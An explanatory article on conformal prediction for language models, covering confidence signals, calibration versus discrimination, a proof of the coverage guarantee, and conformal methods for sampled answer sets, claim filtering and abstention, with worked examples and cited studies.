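# What conformal prediction guarantees reveal about a language model's self-knowledge

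## Confidence, calibration and self-knowledge in a language model

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that provides a guarantee about the output of a predictive model, such as a language model. The user picks an error level α, for example 0.1, and the method produces an output that is correct with probability at least 1 − α. Depending on the task, a correct output is a set of answers that contains a right one or a text with no false claims. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and it requires a set of earlier questions, similar to the new ones, whose answers people have already judged right or wrong.

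Suppose someone applies conformal prediction to a language model with a 90% target, and the system meets that target over ten thousand questions. This doesn't establish that the model knows when it is right, because the system consists of a model and a set of graded questions, and its reliability could come from either. By contrast, a person who promised to be right nine times in ten, and was, would seem to have a good idea of where her knowledge ends. To determine where the system's reliability comes from, we first need to define a model's confidence and what it would mean for a model to "know" it is right.

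### Three signals of confidence

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. A program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. No step in this loop produces an estimate of whether the answer is true. Researchers get such an estimate in three main ways.

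They can compute the probability of the answer itself by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For a question x and an answer y of T tokens,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

The probability a model assigns to an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers tend to get low probabilities whether or not they are good. A common correction takes the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), sequence probability is the only confidence signal that exists by construction; someone has to elicit or interpret the others. It works best when the whole answer is a single token, as with the lettered options of a multiple-choice test. Free text is harder because one answer has many wordings. In an example from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran,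 Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a model asked for the capital of France may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence. Each string is then fairly improbable, even though the model is not uncertain about the city.

The second signal is the confidence a model states when a user asks for it, such as "I am 80% sure." The model generates this statement in the same loop as its other text, and it can be unstable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer costs two points. If all three measured the same quantity, they should rank the questions in a similar order. The rank correlation was 0.13 between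 the number and the label, and slightly negative between the number and the choice to answer or pass. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but the same model passed on about a quarter of those questions when it was allowed to.

A model's confidence can be measured from repeated samples, without asking the model how confident it is. Researchers ask the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 such evaluations and found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are well calibrated when they answer directly. When 70% of a model's answers agree, the shared answer is right about 70% of the time.

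Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer for questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability elsewhere would lower its prediction error, and training tends to make such easy improvements. But to adjust, the model needs an internal estimate, before its first word, of how likely it is to end up giving its favourite answer. This estimate is information about its own output and need not include which answer is correct. This explanation of calibration also predicts where it can fail, and the experiments support the prediction. A model that reasons step by step often cannot predict its final answer, and its agreement figures are poorly calibrated in mathematics. Many models further trained to follow instructions are overconfident.

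Published comparisons disagree about which confidence signal is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking of signals can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. "The model's confidence" can therefore refer to several different things, so a claim about it needs to specify which signal was used.

### Calibrated confidence and discrimination

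A language model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

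A model that is right on 70% of questions and attaches 70% confidence to every answer has zero calibration error. But its confidence can't show anyone which answers to trust, because right and wrong answers get the same number. The model lacks discrimination, the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the AUROC as a bet that, of one right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often this bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means perfect separation.

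Three imaginary models, each right on 70 of 100 questions, show how freely the two properties vary.

| Confidence the model attaches | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% to 50 answers (45 right), 50% to the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 |
| 99% to the 70 right answers, 98% to the 30 wrong ones | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The model in the last row is severely overconfident, but a user who learned which of its two confidence values accompanies its errors could discard every wrong answer. Anyone with a batch of marked answers can correct the overconfidence by relabelling the two values. Relabelling the first-row model's single value would not help a user separate its right answers from its wrong ones. More generally, rescaling the confidence values without changing their order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Calibration can therefore come from outside the model.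 The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about both the conformal procedure and temperature scaling, which adjusts the model's probabilities by a single number fitted to held-out data.

Real models come close to the extremes of the table. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for accurate stated confidence. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise. Before training, the model nearly always stated one of a few high confidence values, and training mostly changed how often it used each one until its average confidence matched its accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues found something similar when they compared confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. Stated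 confidence had about half the calibration error of sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but it also had half the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Stated confidence was well calibrated because it stayed near the base rate.

*Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, overconfidence, on three sets of medical questions. The average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol exceeded its accuracy by 8 to 16 percentage points, and that of the model Jev by 6 to 14. Jev's confidence still separated right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 on one set and 0.65 on the set where separation was weakest. The AUROC is better evidence of self-knowledge than the overconfidence is, because an outsider with marked answers could use them to remove most of the overconfidence but not to create the separation.

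### What "know" could mean

The modern form of the question goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022), an Anthropic study of base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options in multiple-choice questions. When the researchers showed a model its own answer and asked whether it was true, the answers it rated more than 50% likely to be true were correct far more often than its answers overall. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model did this well on new trivia (AUROC 0.86) but poorly on a passage-completion task (0.61), where its confidence was also badly calibrated.

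Kadavath and colleagues recognized that a model could predict its own failures just by learning which questions are hard for everybody. To check, they took two models of the same size with different training data and looked at the questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. Model A gave itself an average 46% chance of being right on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model B got right. Model B gave itself 48% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only A got right. The models' confidence therefore reflected some information specific to each model, which made a difference of about six percentage points.

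The title's "know" covers at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the model contains information about which of its answers are right. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes what a system contains from what it uses and from what its self-assessment can draw on. It cites an experiment by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe detected one model's errors with an AUROC of 0.85, while the model's own verdict on its answers reached 0.74. On those figures, the model contained more information about its errors than it could report. Probes need careful controls, however, because a probe can succeed by picking up on the question's wording, such as the mention of someone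 obscure. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did as well as the probe at the layer where the signal first appeared.

A stronger claim is that the model can use this information in what it reports or does. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems predicted correctness no better than chance before it solved them (AUROC 0.50), but was quite informative afterwards (0.79). The best evidence that models use confidence to make decisions comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o a thousand four-option questions, then repeated them with permission to decline. It declined 57%, mostly those on which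 its earlier confidence had been low. In a second model, Gemma 3 27B, they showed that confidence causes such behaviour by adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern directly to the internal activations. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence extreme and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme.

It is less clear whether that confidence amounted to knowledge, since a model can act on confidence that has little to do with whether it is right. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only from 64% to 69%. If its confidence had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, declining that many questions would have eliminated every error. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59.

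Other models do not act on their confidence even when the stakes are plain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for an error. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is at least zero when c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ/(1 + λ). At a penalty of 100 this threshold is 99%, yet the models still answered almost every question. Scores improved greatly when the researchers themselves applied the rule to the models' stated confidence. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because on the hardest test the improved scores were still below the zero that a system would get by abstaining on every question. The contrast with GPT-4o may be due in large part to wording. Kumaran and colleagues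 told their models that it was better to be safe than sorry, and for a later experiment they had to try twenty paraphrases of an instruction before settling on one that made Gemma decline reliably.

The most demanding claim is that the model has privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about its own correctness that an equally able outsider lacks. Kadavath and colleagues were looking for this with their two models. Ordinary competence is easy to mistake for it. If a model declines a question about the mayor of a small village in 1911, it has used information about its likely failure, but any sensible observer would have guessed the same from the question. Recent tests have found little privileged self-knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) found that models generally predicted their own correctness no better than unrelated models did. Such a model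 could still be good at catching its own mistakes, but it would be using information that a knowledgeable outsider also has.

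## How labelled examples produce the coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction provides what statisticians call a coverage guarantee, where coverage is the probability that the set of answers contains a right one. The guarantee relies on a fact about ranks. If twenty different numbers arrive in random order, the last is as likely as any other to be the largest. The guarantee doesn't depend on any of the kinds of self-knowledge that Kadavath and colleagues and later researchers looked for.

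Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. With Glenn Shafer, they wrote the first book on it, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). The original version refits the model for every candidate answer to every new question, which is impractical for a large language model. Most people now use split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It uses the trained model without changing it and needs only a separate batch of labelled examples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) is the standard modern account of the theory.

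### The procedure on multiple-choice questions

Suppose a model gives a probability to each of the four options in a multiple-choice question, and the four probabilities add up to 1. A developer has n other questions, with their correct answers, that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) presents conformal prediction for classifiers in four steps.

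1. Choose a score. Here it is one minus the probability the model gives an option: s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x) for question x and option y. A high score means the option got little probability.
2. For each calibration question, compute the score of the right option and ignore the other three. This gives n numbers, S₁, …, Sₙ.
3. Sort these numbers and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean "round up".
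4. For a new question, compute the scores of all four options and keep every option that scores no higher than q.

With 19 calibration questions and an error level of 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the second-largest of the 19 scores. Say the largest is 0.95, from a question where the model gave the right option only 5%, and the second-largest is 0.83. The rule is then to keep any option with a probability of at least 17%. For one new question it might work out like this:

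| Option | Probability | Score | In the answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.48 | yes |
| B | 0.29 | 0.71 | yes |
| C | 0.12 | 0.88 | no |
| D | 0.07 | 0.93 | no |

The answer set is {A, B}. On a question where the model gave one option 90%, the set would contain that option alone.

The n + 1 in the formula matters when there are few calibration questions. With 20 of them, the ordinary 90th percentile would be the 18th smallest score, and coverage would be only 18/21, about 86%. The formula picks the 19th instead. With fewer than nine questions and α = 0.1, k is larger than n, so there is no k-th smallest score. The convention is then to set the threshold to infinity and keep every option, which satisfies the guarantee but gives the user no information.

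### The proof

The right option for the new question is not yet known, but it also has a score, S₂₀. The answer set contains that option exactly when S₂₀ is no higher than the threshold, so coverage depends on where S₂₀ falls among the 19 known scores.

Assume for now that all 20 scores differ. The new score can have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 20 (the largest). If its rank is 18 or less, it is below the threshold and the set includes the right option. If its rank is 19 or 20, the set leaves that option out. When each rank has probability 1/20, coverage is 18/20, or 90%.

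The ranks are equally likely if the 20 questions, paired with their right answers, are exchangeable. If Zᵢ is the i-th pair, exchangeability means that (Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁) has the same joint distribution as any reordering of it. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) gives a simpler description, that every order is equally likely, whatever the values turn out to be. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. So are questions from a fixed bank that someone shuffles and then splits into calibration and test sets. Those questions aren't independent, since drawing one removes it from the bank, but every order is equally likely. The assumption can fail when questions from real users differ from the calibration questions, as they often do.

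For any n and α with k no larger than n, and with no ties, the proof goes as follows.

The threshold S₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest calibration score. By the rule for keeping options, the set contains the right answer if and only if Sₙ₊₁ ≤ S₍ₖ₎.

Let R be the rank of Sₙ₊₁ among all n + 1 scores. If the new score is below S₍ₖ₎, at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller than it, so R ≤ k. If it is above S₍ₖ₎, at least k are smaller, so R ≥ k + 1. The right answer is therefore in the set exactly when R ≤ k.

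The same function s turns each question and its right answer into a score. Since the questions are exchangeable, the scores are too, so R is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1. So P(R ≤ k) = k/(n + 1).

**Arithmetic.** Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, it is at least that number and less than one above it. Dividing by n + 1 gives

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

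The left-hand inequality is the coverage guarantee. The right-hand one, which Lei and colleagues proved in 2018, limits how far coverage can exceed the target. With 1,000 calibration questions, the excess is below a tenth of a percentage point.

The proof's only assumption about the world is that the questions, paired with their right answers, are exchangeable. The model enters the proof through s, which only has to apply the same rule to every question. If the developer swapped the model for a much worse one, or even used random scores, all 20 scores would change, but the new question's score would still have an 18 in 20 chance of ranking among the lowest 18. The mathematics is elementary. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) derives most of conformal prediction from a few basic facts about exchangeability, and states that none of its results are new or difficult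 to prove.

The guarantee holds only if the developer chooses the score without using the calibration answers. Suppose she tries ten prompts on the calibration questions and keeps the one that does best. The score now suits those questions better than new ones, so the calibration scores tend to be too low, and so does the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a similar case as an exercise, in which someone loses the guarantee by picking between two models based on their error on the calibration set. A model that had memorized the calibration questions in training would cause the same problem. A poor model can meet this condition as easily as a good one.

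### Ties

Scores often tie when they come from a language model's stated confidence, because a model may use only a few different values, as Qwen3-8B did.

Suppose ties are broken at random. The new score's rank is then still equally likely to be anything from 1 to n + 1, and the right option is in the set whenever that rank is k or less. Coverage is therefore still at least k/(n + 1). With ties, the right option can also be included at a rank above k if its score equals the threshold q, because the rule keeps such options.

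Ties between scores can push coverage above the upper bound. If a model gives 25% to each of the four options on every question, all the scores and the threshold are 0.75, so every set contains all four options and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the excess is at most the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score, and they add that probability to the upper bound. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a developer can restore the tighter bound by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores.

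### What it means to exclude an option

The same procedure can be read as a permutation test, a standard way of checking whether an observation fits in with others. Take each option in turn, pretend it is the right answer, and see how the completed question compares with the calibration questions. For option y of the new question x, the test computes

p(y) = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x, y)) / (n + 1),

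and the answer set consists of the options for which this p-value is above α. In the example, option C scored 0.88. Only one calibration score, the 0.95, is that high, so its p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. That isn't above 0.1, and C is out. Option B scored 0.71, which at least two calibration scores exceed. Its p-value is at least 0.15, and it stays.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, argue that the hypothesis being tested is that all n + 1 examples are exchangeable. They also show that a set built this way has the guaranteed coverage whenever the data are exchangeable, whatever test statistic is used. On this reading, excluding option C means that a right answer with so little probability would be unusual by the standard of the 19 graded questions. The p-value of 0.10 is neither the model's probability for C, which was 0.12,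 nor the probability that C is right.

### What the 90% is a percentage of

The probability in the guarantee covers the random draw of both the calibration questions and the new question. Suppose that in each of many trials, someone draws 19 fresh calibration questions, computes a threshold from them, and uses it to build an answer set for one new question. Over a long series of trials, the set contains the right option at least 90% of the time.

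Shafer and Vovk trace this way of thinking to Jerzy Neyman's confidence intervals of 1937, and explain it with bets. Before any questions are drawn, it is safe to offer 9 to 1 odds that a 90% set will contain the right answer. After seeing the set, the person who made the offer may want to withdraw it. A set that contains all four options is certain to include the right answer. A set can also be empty, and so certain to be wrong. If the calibration scores are low and the threshold is 0.60, an option needs a probability of at least 40% to be included, so a new question with probabilities of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% gets an empty set. Both kinds of set are compatible with 90% coverage, because the 90% describes the procedure. It is harder to determine whether the procedure can guarantee anything about one particular question.

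A developer usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold on thousands of questions. Her coverage, the share of those questions whose prediction sets contain a correct answer, depends on which calibration questions she happened to draw. If she drew too many hard ones, the threshold is high and coverage is above 90%; if she drew too many easy ones, coverage is below 90%. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) calculated how large this variation is.

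For a fixed threshold q, coverage is the share of all possible questions whose right option scores no higher than q, which is q's percentile among all right-option scores. If the questions are independent draws and the scores have no ties, the percentiles of the calibration scores are independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Since q is the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores, coverage is the 18th smallest of 19 such numbers and follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. In general, the distribution is Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

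With 19 calibration questions, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. About 42% of calibration sets of this size produce coverage below 90%, and about 8% produce coverage below 80%. With 1,000 calibration questions, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01, and coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 is sufficient for most purposes. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many.

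The usual coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so a developer who wants assurance about her own threshold needs a stricter rule. With 1,000 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the usual threshold is the 901st smallest score. If she uses the 913th instead, there is at least a 90% chance that her threshold will give coverage of 90% or more. This stronger guarantee requires independent draws, not just exchangeable ones.

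This calculation doesn't depend on the model either. Percentiles are evenly spread whatever the scores look like, so an excellent model and a terrible one have the same Beta(18, 2) distribution of coverage, provided neither produces tied scores. Coverage figures alone, even from many calibration sets, therefore can't be used to tell the two models apart.

Coverage measures how often the conformal set contains the true outcome, which can differ from how often the underlying system is safe. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, found that several papers confused the two when using conformal prediction to certify the safety of control systems. Their counterexample has only two calibration trials, each scored 0 if safe and 1 if unsafe. At a nominal error level of 0.8, for example, the conformal set contains only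 the safe outcome, unless both trials were unsafe, when it contains both outcomes. If the true failure rate is 30%, the safe-only set has 70% coverage. To reach 80%, the set has to contain both outcomes and so rule nothing out, which happens in 9% of draws. The theorem guarantees at least 80% coverage in at least 4% of draws, so it holds. But an engineer who saw one safe and one unsafe trial would get the safe-only set, and would be wrong to conclude from it that the system fails at most 20% of the time.

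### Where the model's quality would have mattered

Without labelled calibration questions, the coverage guarantee would depend on the model having an accurate sense of its own uncertainty. We could still build a set for each question by adding options, most probable first, until their probabilities total at least 90%. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, these sets would contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this procedure fails in practice because the probabilities aren't exact. For example, if a model gave its most probable option 95% on every question but that option was right only 60% of the time, each set would hold one option and coverage would be 60%.

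Split conformal prediction gives a different result for the same model because the graded questions include many on which the right option had a very high score. These scores raise the threshold, and the sets grow until they reach the target coverage. The correction comes from the labels that people supplied when they marked the answers. The developer supplies only a score fixed in advance. The guarantee then holds as long as the new question is exchangeable with the graded ones, even if the model is inaccurate and its probabilities are no guide to when it is wrong.

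## How the guarantee is applied to free-text answers

A multiple-choice question has a short list of options, so a program can score every one, and a set that contains the whole list is certain to include the right answer. The possible answers to a free-text question like "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?" are all the texts a model could write. No program could score them one by one, and many of them are right.

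Researchers have adapted conformal prediction to free-text answers in three main ways. They collect several sampled answers into a set, delete doubtful claims from a single text, or let the system decline to answer. Each method has its own guarantee, but a useless output can satisfy it: a list of every possible text, an empty text, or a refusal, respectively.

### Answer sets from repeated sampling

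In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) build an answer set by repeatedly asking the model the same question. Their program loops through three steps.

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard the answer if the model gave it too little probability, or if it is too similar to one already in the set. Otherwise add it.
3. Compute a score for the set as a whole. If the score reaches a threshold, stop and return the set. If not, go back to step 1, up to a limit of 20 samples.

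The third step is a rule for when to stop sampling. If each sample independently had the same known chance p of being right, k samples would all be wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.3, seven samples would bring that below 10%. Nobody knows p for a new question, so Quach and colleagues set the stopping rule with calibration data. They tried several scores for the set, including the number of samples taken so far, the highest probability of any answer in the set, and the sum of those probabilities.

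This procedure has three thresholds (for similarity, for quality and for stopping), so the argument from ranks, which sets a single threshold, doesn't directly apply. Quach and colleagues use a method called Learn Then Test instead. They take a combination of thresholds, run it on n calibration questions, and count the questions for which the set contains no acceptable answer. If there are f such failures, the p-value is

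P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ f),

the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were α. With 1,000 questions and α = 0.1, 80 failures give a p-value of about 0.02, which is good evidence that the true rate is below 10%. With 90 failures the p-value is about 0.16, and the result could easily be luck.

If researchers tested thousands of combinations this way, a few would pass by chance. To prevent this, they use part of the labelled data to rank the combinations from most to least promising. They then test the combinations in that order on the rest of the data and stop at the first one that fails. From those that passed, they choose one that gives small sets and wastes few samples.

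With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of calibration data, the chosen rule produces a set containing at least one acceptable answer for at least a fraction 1 − α of new questions. In the experiments, δ is 0.05. This is the stricter kind of guarantee, which covers a developer's own thresholds and requires independent draws.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, using models that are small by current standards (LLaMA-13B for the trivia). The failure rate, averaged over 100 trials per task, never exceeded the target. But the guarantee applies to the set as a whole, and most of the answers in it can be wrong. In one example, about ship debris found off the Oregon coast, the program returned eight summaries, and only the last was acceptable. It was the nineteenth sample the program had drawn.

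### The limit set by what the model can generate

If all 20 samples are wrong, no threshold can put a right answer in the set. On a multiple-choice test, including every option guarantees coverage, but a free-text question has no complete list of options to include. Quach and colleagues point out that the lowest error level their method can reach is the share of questions on which all 20 samples are wrong. If a user asks for a lower level, the procedure finds no valid combination of thresholds and returns nothing.

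Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate this limit from the calibration data. They sample K answers to each calibration question and count the questions for which none is acceptable. Their minimum risk level is

α_min = (number of calibration questions with no acceptable sample) / (n + 1).

Suppose that 150 of 999 calibration questions have no acceptable sample. α_min is then 150/1,000, or 15%. In practice the target must be at least 15.1%, because the calibration rule assumes the worst case and counts the new question as another failure. The ranking argument gives the same figure. A question with no right answer among its samples has an infinite score, since no threshold would admit a right answer. At α = 0.1 the threshold is the 900th smallest score, but only 849 scores are finite. The threshold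 is therefore infinite, and the program returns every sample and still falls short of 90%.

Li and colleagues ran the method with 20 samples per question on six datasets and five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Coverage usually fell short of the target when the target error was below α_min, but met it or came close when the target error was above α_min. Drawing more samples lowered α_min, with diminishing returns.

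They also found that when the model's most likely answer was wrong, the 20 samples often included an acceptable one, and they conclude that a single answer understates what a model can do. This finding is evidence of what the model can produce, but only weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a model may generate an acceptable answer without being able to pick it out from the others.

Another response to the limit, used in *COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), is to sample a few answers and add the right one if it is missing. The model then assigns a probability to each candidate, and the usual threshold determines which ones stay. With Llama-2-7B on trivia questions and a target of 90%, coverage was 89.8%. In the same comparison, the method of Quach and colleagues worked only for a limited range of targets.

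But COPU adds the right answer to the test questions as well as the calibration questions, and in real use nobody has that answer to add. The 89.8% is the share of questions on which the model gives the added answer enough probability. This figure could help compare models, but a user would not get that coverage.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A set of eight biographies is little use to someone who asked for one. Quach and colleagues partly addressed this by calibrating a second rule, which highlights the sentences in a set that are likely to be right. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to give a guarantee for a single text.

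Their idea rests on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The full answer to the question about Lincoln is "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky", and it entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky." For any text y, let E(y) be the set of all statements that entail y:

E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y}.

A text y is correct exactly when the true answer y* belongs to E(y), the set of statements that entail y. A vaguer text has a larger set, because more statements entail "Lincoln was born in the United States" than "Lincoln was born in Kentucky." Enlarging a conformal set until it covers the truth therefore corresponds to making a text less specific until it is correct. The empty text is always correct, because every statement entails it.

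Mohri and Hashimoto make texts less specific by deleting claims:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. A language model splits the answer into single claims.
3. A scorer gives each claim a number, with higher numbers for claims that seem more likely to be true.
4. The program deletes every claim that does not score above the threshold.
5. A language model merges the remaining claims into a new text.

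To set the threshold, people mark each claim in n calibration texts as true or false. For each text, the program records the score of the highest-scoring false claim. Suppose a biography's four claims score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the last two are false. The program records 0.6, because deleting every claim that scores 0.6 or lower removes both errors and keeps both true claims. If the claim at 0.9 were the false one, the program would record 0.9, and removing the error would mean deleting the entire text. If a text has no false claims, any threshold leaves it free of errors.

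The developer then computes the threshold q as for multiple-choice questions, using the n recorded numbers as scores. The new text also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody knows which claim it is. The filtered text contains no false claims exactly when that claim scores no higher than q. By exchangeability, this happens with probability at least 1 − α.

The guarantee covers the whole text, so a single false claim among twenty true ones counts as a failure. An empty text meets the guarantee, so claim filtering has a fallback that sampling lacks and can reach any error level down to 1/(n + 1), however poor the model is. The proof assumes that merging the remaining claims into a text neither adds nor removes a claim. A language model does the merging and could introduce an error, so Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of claims alongside the text.

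They tested the method with GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24. The inputs were the first 50 from each of three datasets: FActScore, which asks for biographies; Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries; and MATH, a set of mathematics problems in which each step of a solution counts as a claim. The researchers labelled the claims by hand, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. They compared five scoring rules:

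- a random number;
- order of appearance, with earlier claims scoring higher;
- GPT-4's stated confidence in the claim, from 0 to 1;
- agreement across samples, for which GPT-4 answers the question five more times and then checks how many of those answers support the claim;
- an "oracle" that uses the true labels, as an upper bound on what any scorer could achieve.

The guarantee holds for all five scoring rules, including the random numbers, because the proof doesn't depend on the score's quality. The rules differ in how many true claims they delete along with the false ones. Among the rules usable in practice, agreement across samples did particularly well.

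| Dataset | Texts with no false claim, before filtering | After filtering by agreement | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25–30% | about 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| MATH | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

To check the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto randomly split each dataset in half 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half, and measured the share of texts without false claims in the other. On average, this share was very close to the target. It varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.09, which is unsurprising with only 25 calibration texts. Vovk's formula gives about 0.08 for a calibration set of that size and an 80% target, not counting noise from the test half.

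The filter meets the guarantee by deleting claims, sometimes all of them. At the 80% target, most biographies lost about half of their claims but remained informative. GPT-4's entry for "John Estes" listed four men, and the filter kept only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. For a Colombian high jumper it kept nothing, and the merged text included advice to try a search engine. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It wrongly took i⁻²⁵ to be i and answered 3i. The filter deleted that step and the answer, leaving the unfinished expression i + i⁻²⁵ + i.

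These figures describe a model from 2023, and newer models start from different error rates. Deleting one step of an argument can also make the rest useless, because the steps depend on one another, and better models don't remove this weakness in the design.

### Choosing among whole drafts

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, choose among whole answers without editing them. They sample 20 answers to each question and multiply the scores of the claims in each one. Their method rejects every answer whose product is below a threshold, then either returns one of the remaining answers at random or abstains.

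Abstention has a fixed weight of 0.1, and the 20 drafts share the other 0.9 equally. If all 20 survive, the system abstains 10% of the time. If five survive, their total weight is 0.9 × 5/20 = 0.225, and the chance of abstaining rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.225), or 31%. If none survives, the system always abstains.

Calibration uses the chance that the system returns a draft with a false claim, averaged over the calibration questions. If one of the five surviving drafts is wrong, that question contributes 0.045/0.325, or about 14%. A stricter threshold can raise this chance by rejecting a correct draft while the wrong one survives. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore assign each question its highest chance of error at the current threshold or any stricter one. They then use the lowest threshold at which the average, with a small correction for the new question, is no more than α.

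One experiment compared choosing whole drafts with claim filtering on 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers, GPT-4o scored the claims and GPT-5.4 labelled them true or false. Both methods met their targets. On the mathematics problems, claim filtering left a great many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. Choosing whole drafts left fewer incomplete, and the share of returned solutions that were complete rose as the target became stricter.

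The results on biographies were less favourable to the whole-draft method. GPT-5.4 rated the outputs, including refusals, for helpfulness, fluency and completeness, and gave the filtered texts higher scores on average. Among the biographies returned, a slightly smaller share of the whole drafts than of the filtered texts were free of false claims. The whole-draft method had reached the same target partly by abstaining on people the model knew little about, because an abstention always counts as correct.

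### Abstention

A system that can decline to answer needs only one score per question and one threshold. The simplest promise is a limit on how often the system answers and is wrong:

P(the system answers and the answer is wrong) ≤ α.

To keep it, a developer looks for the lowest threshold at which

(number of calibration questions answered wrongly + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

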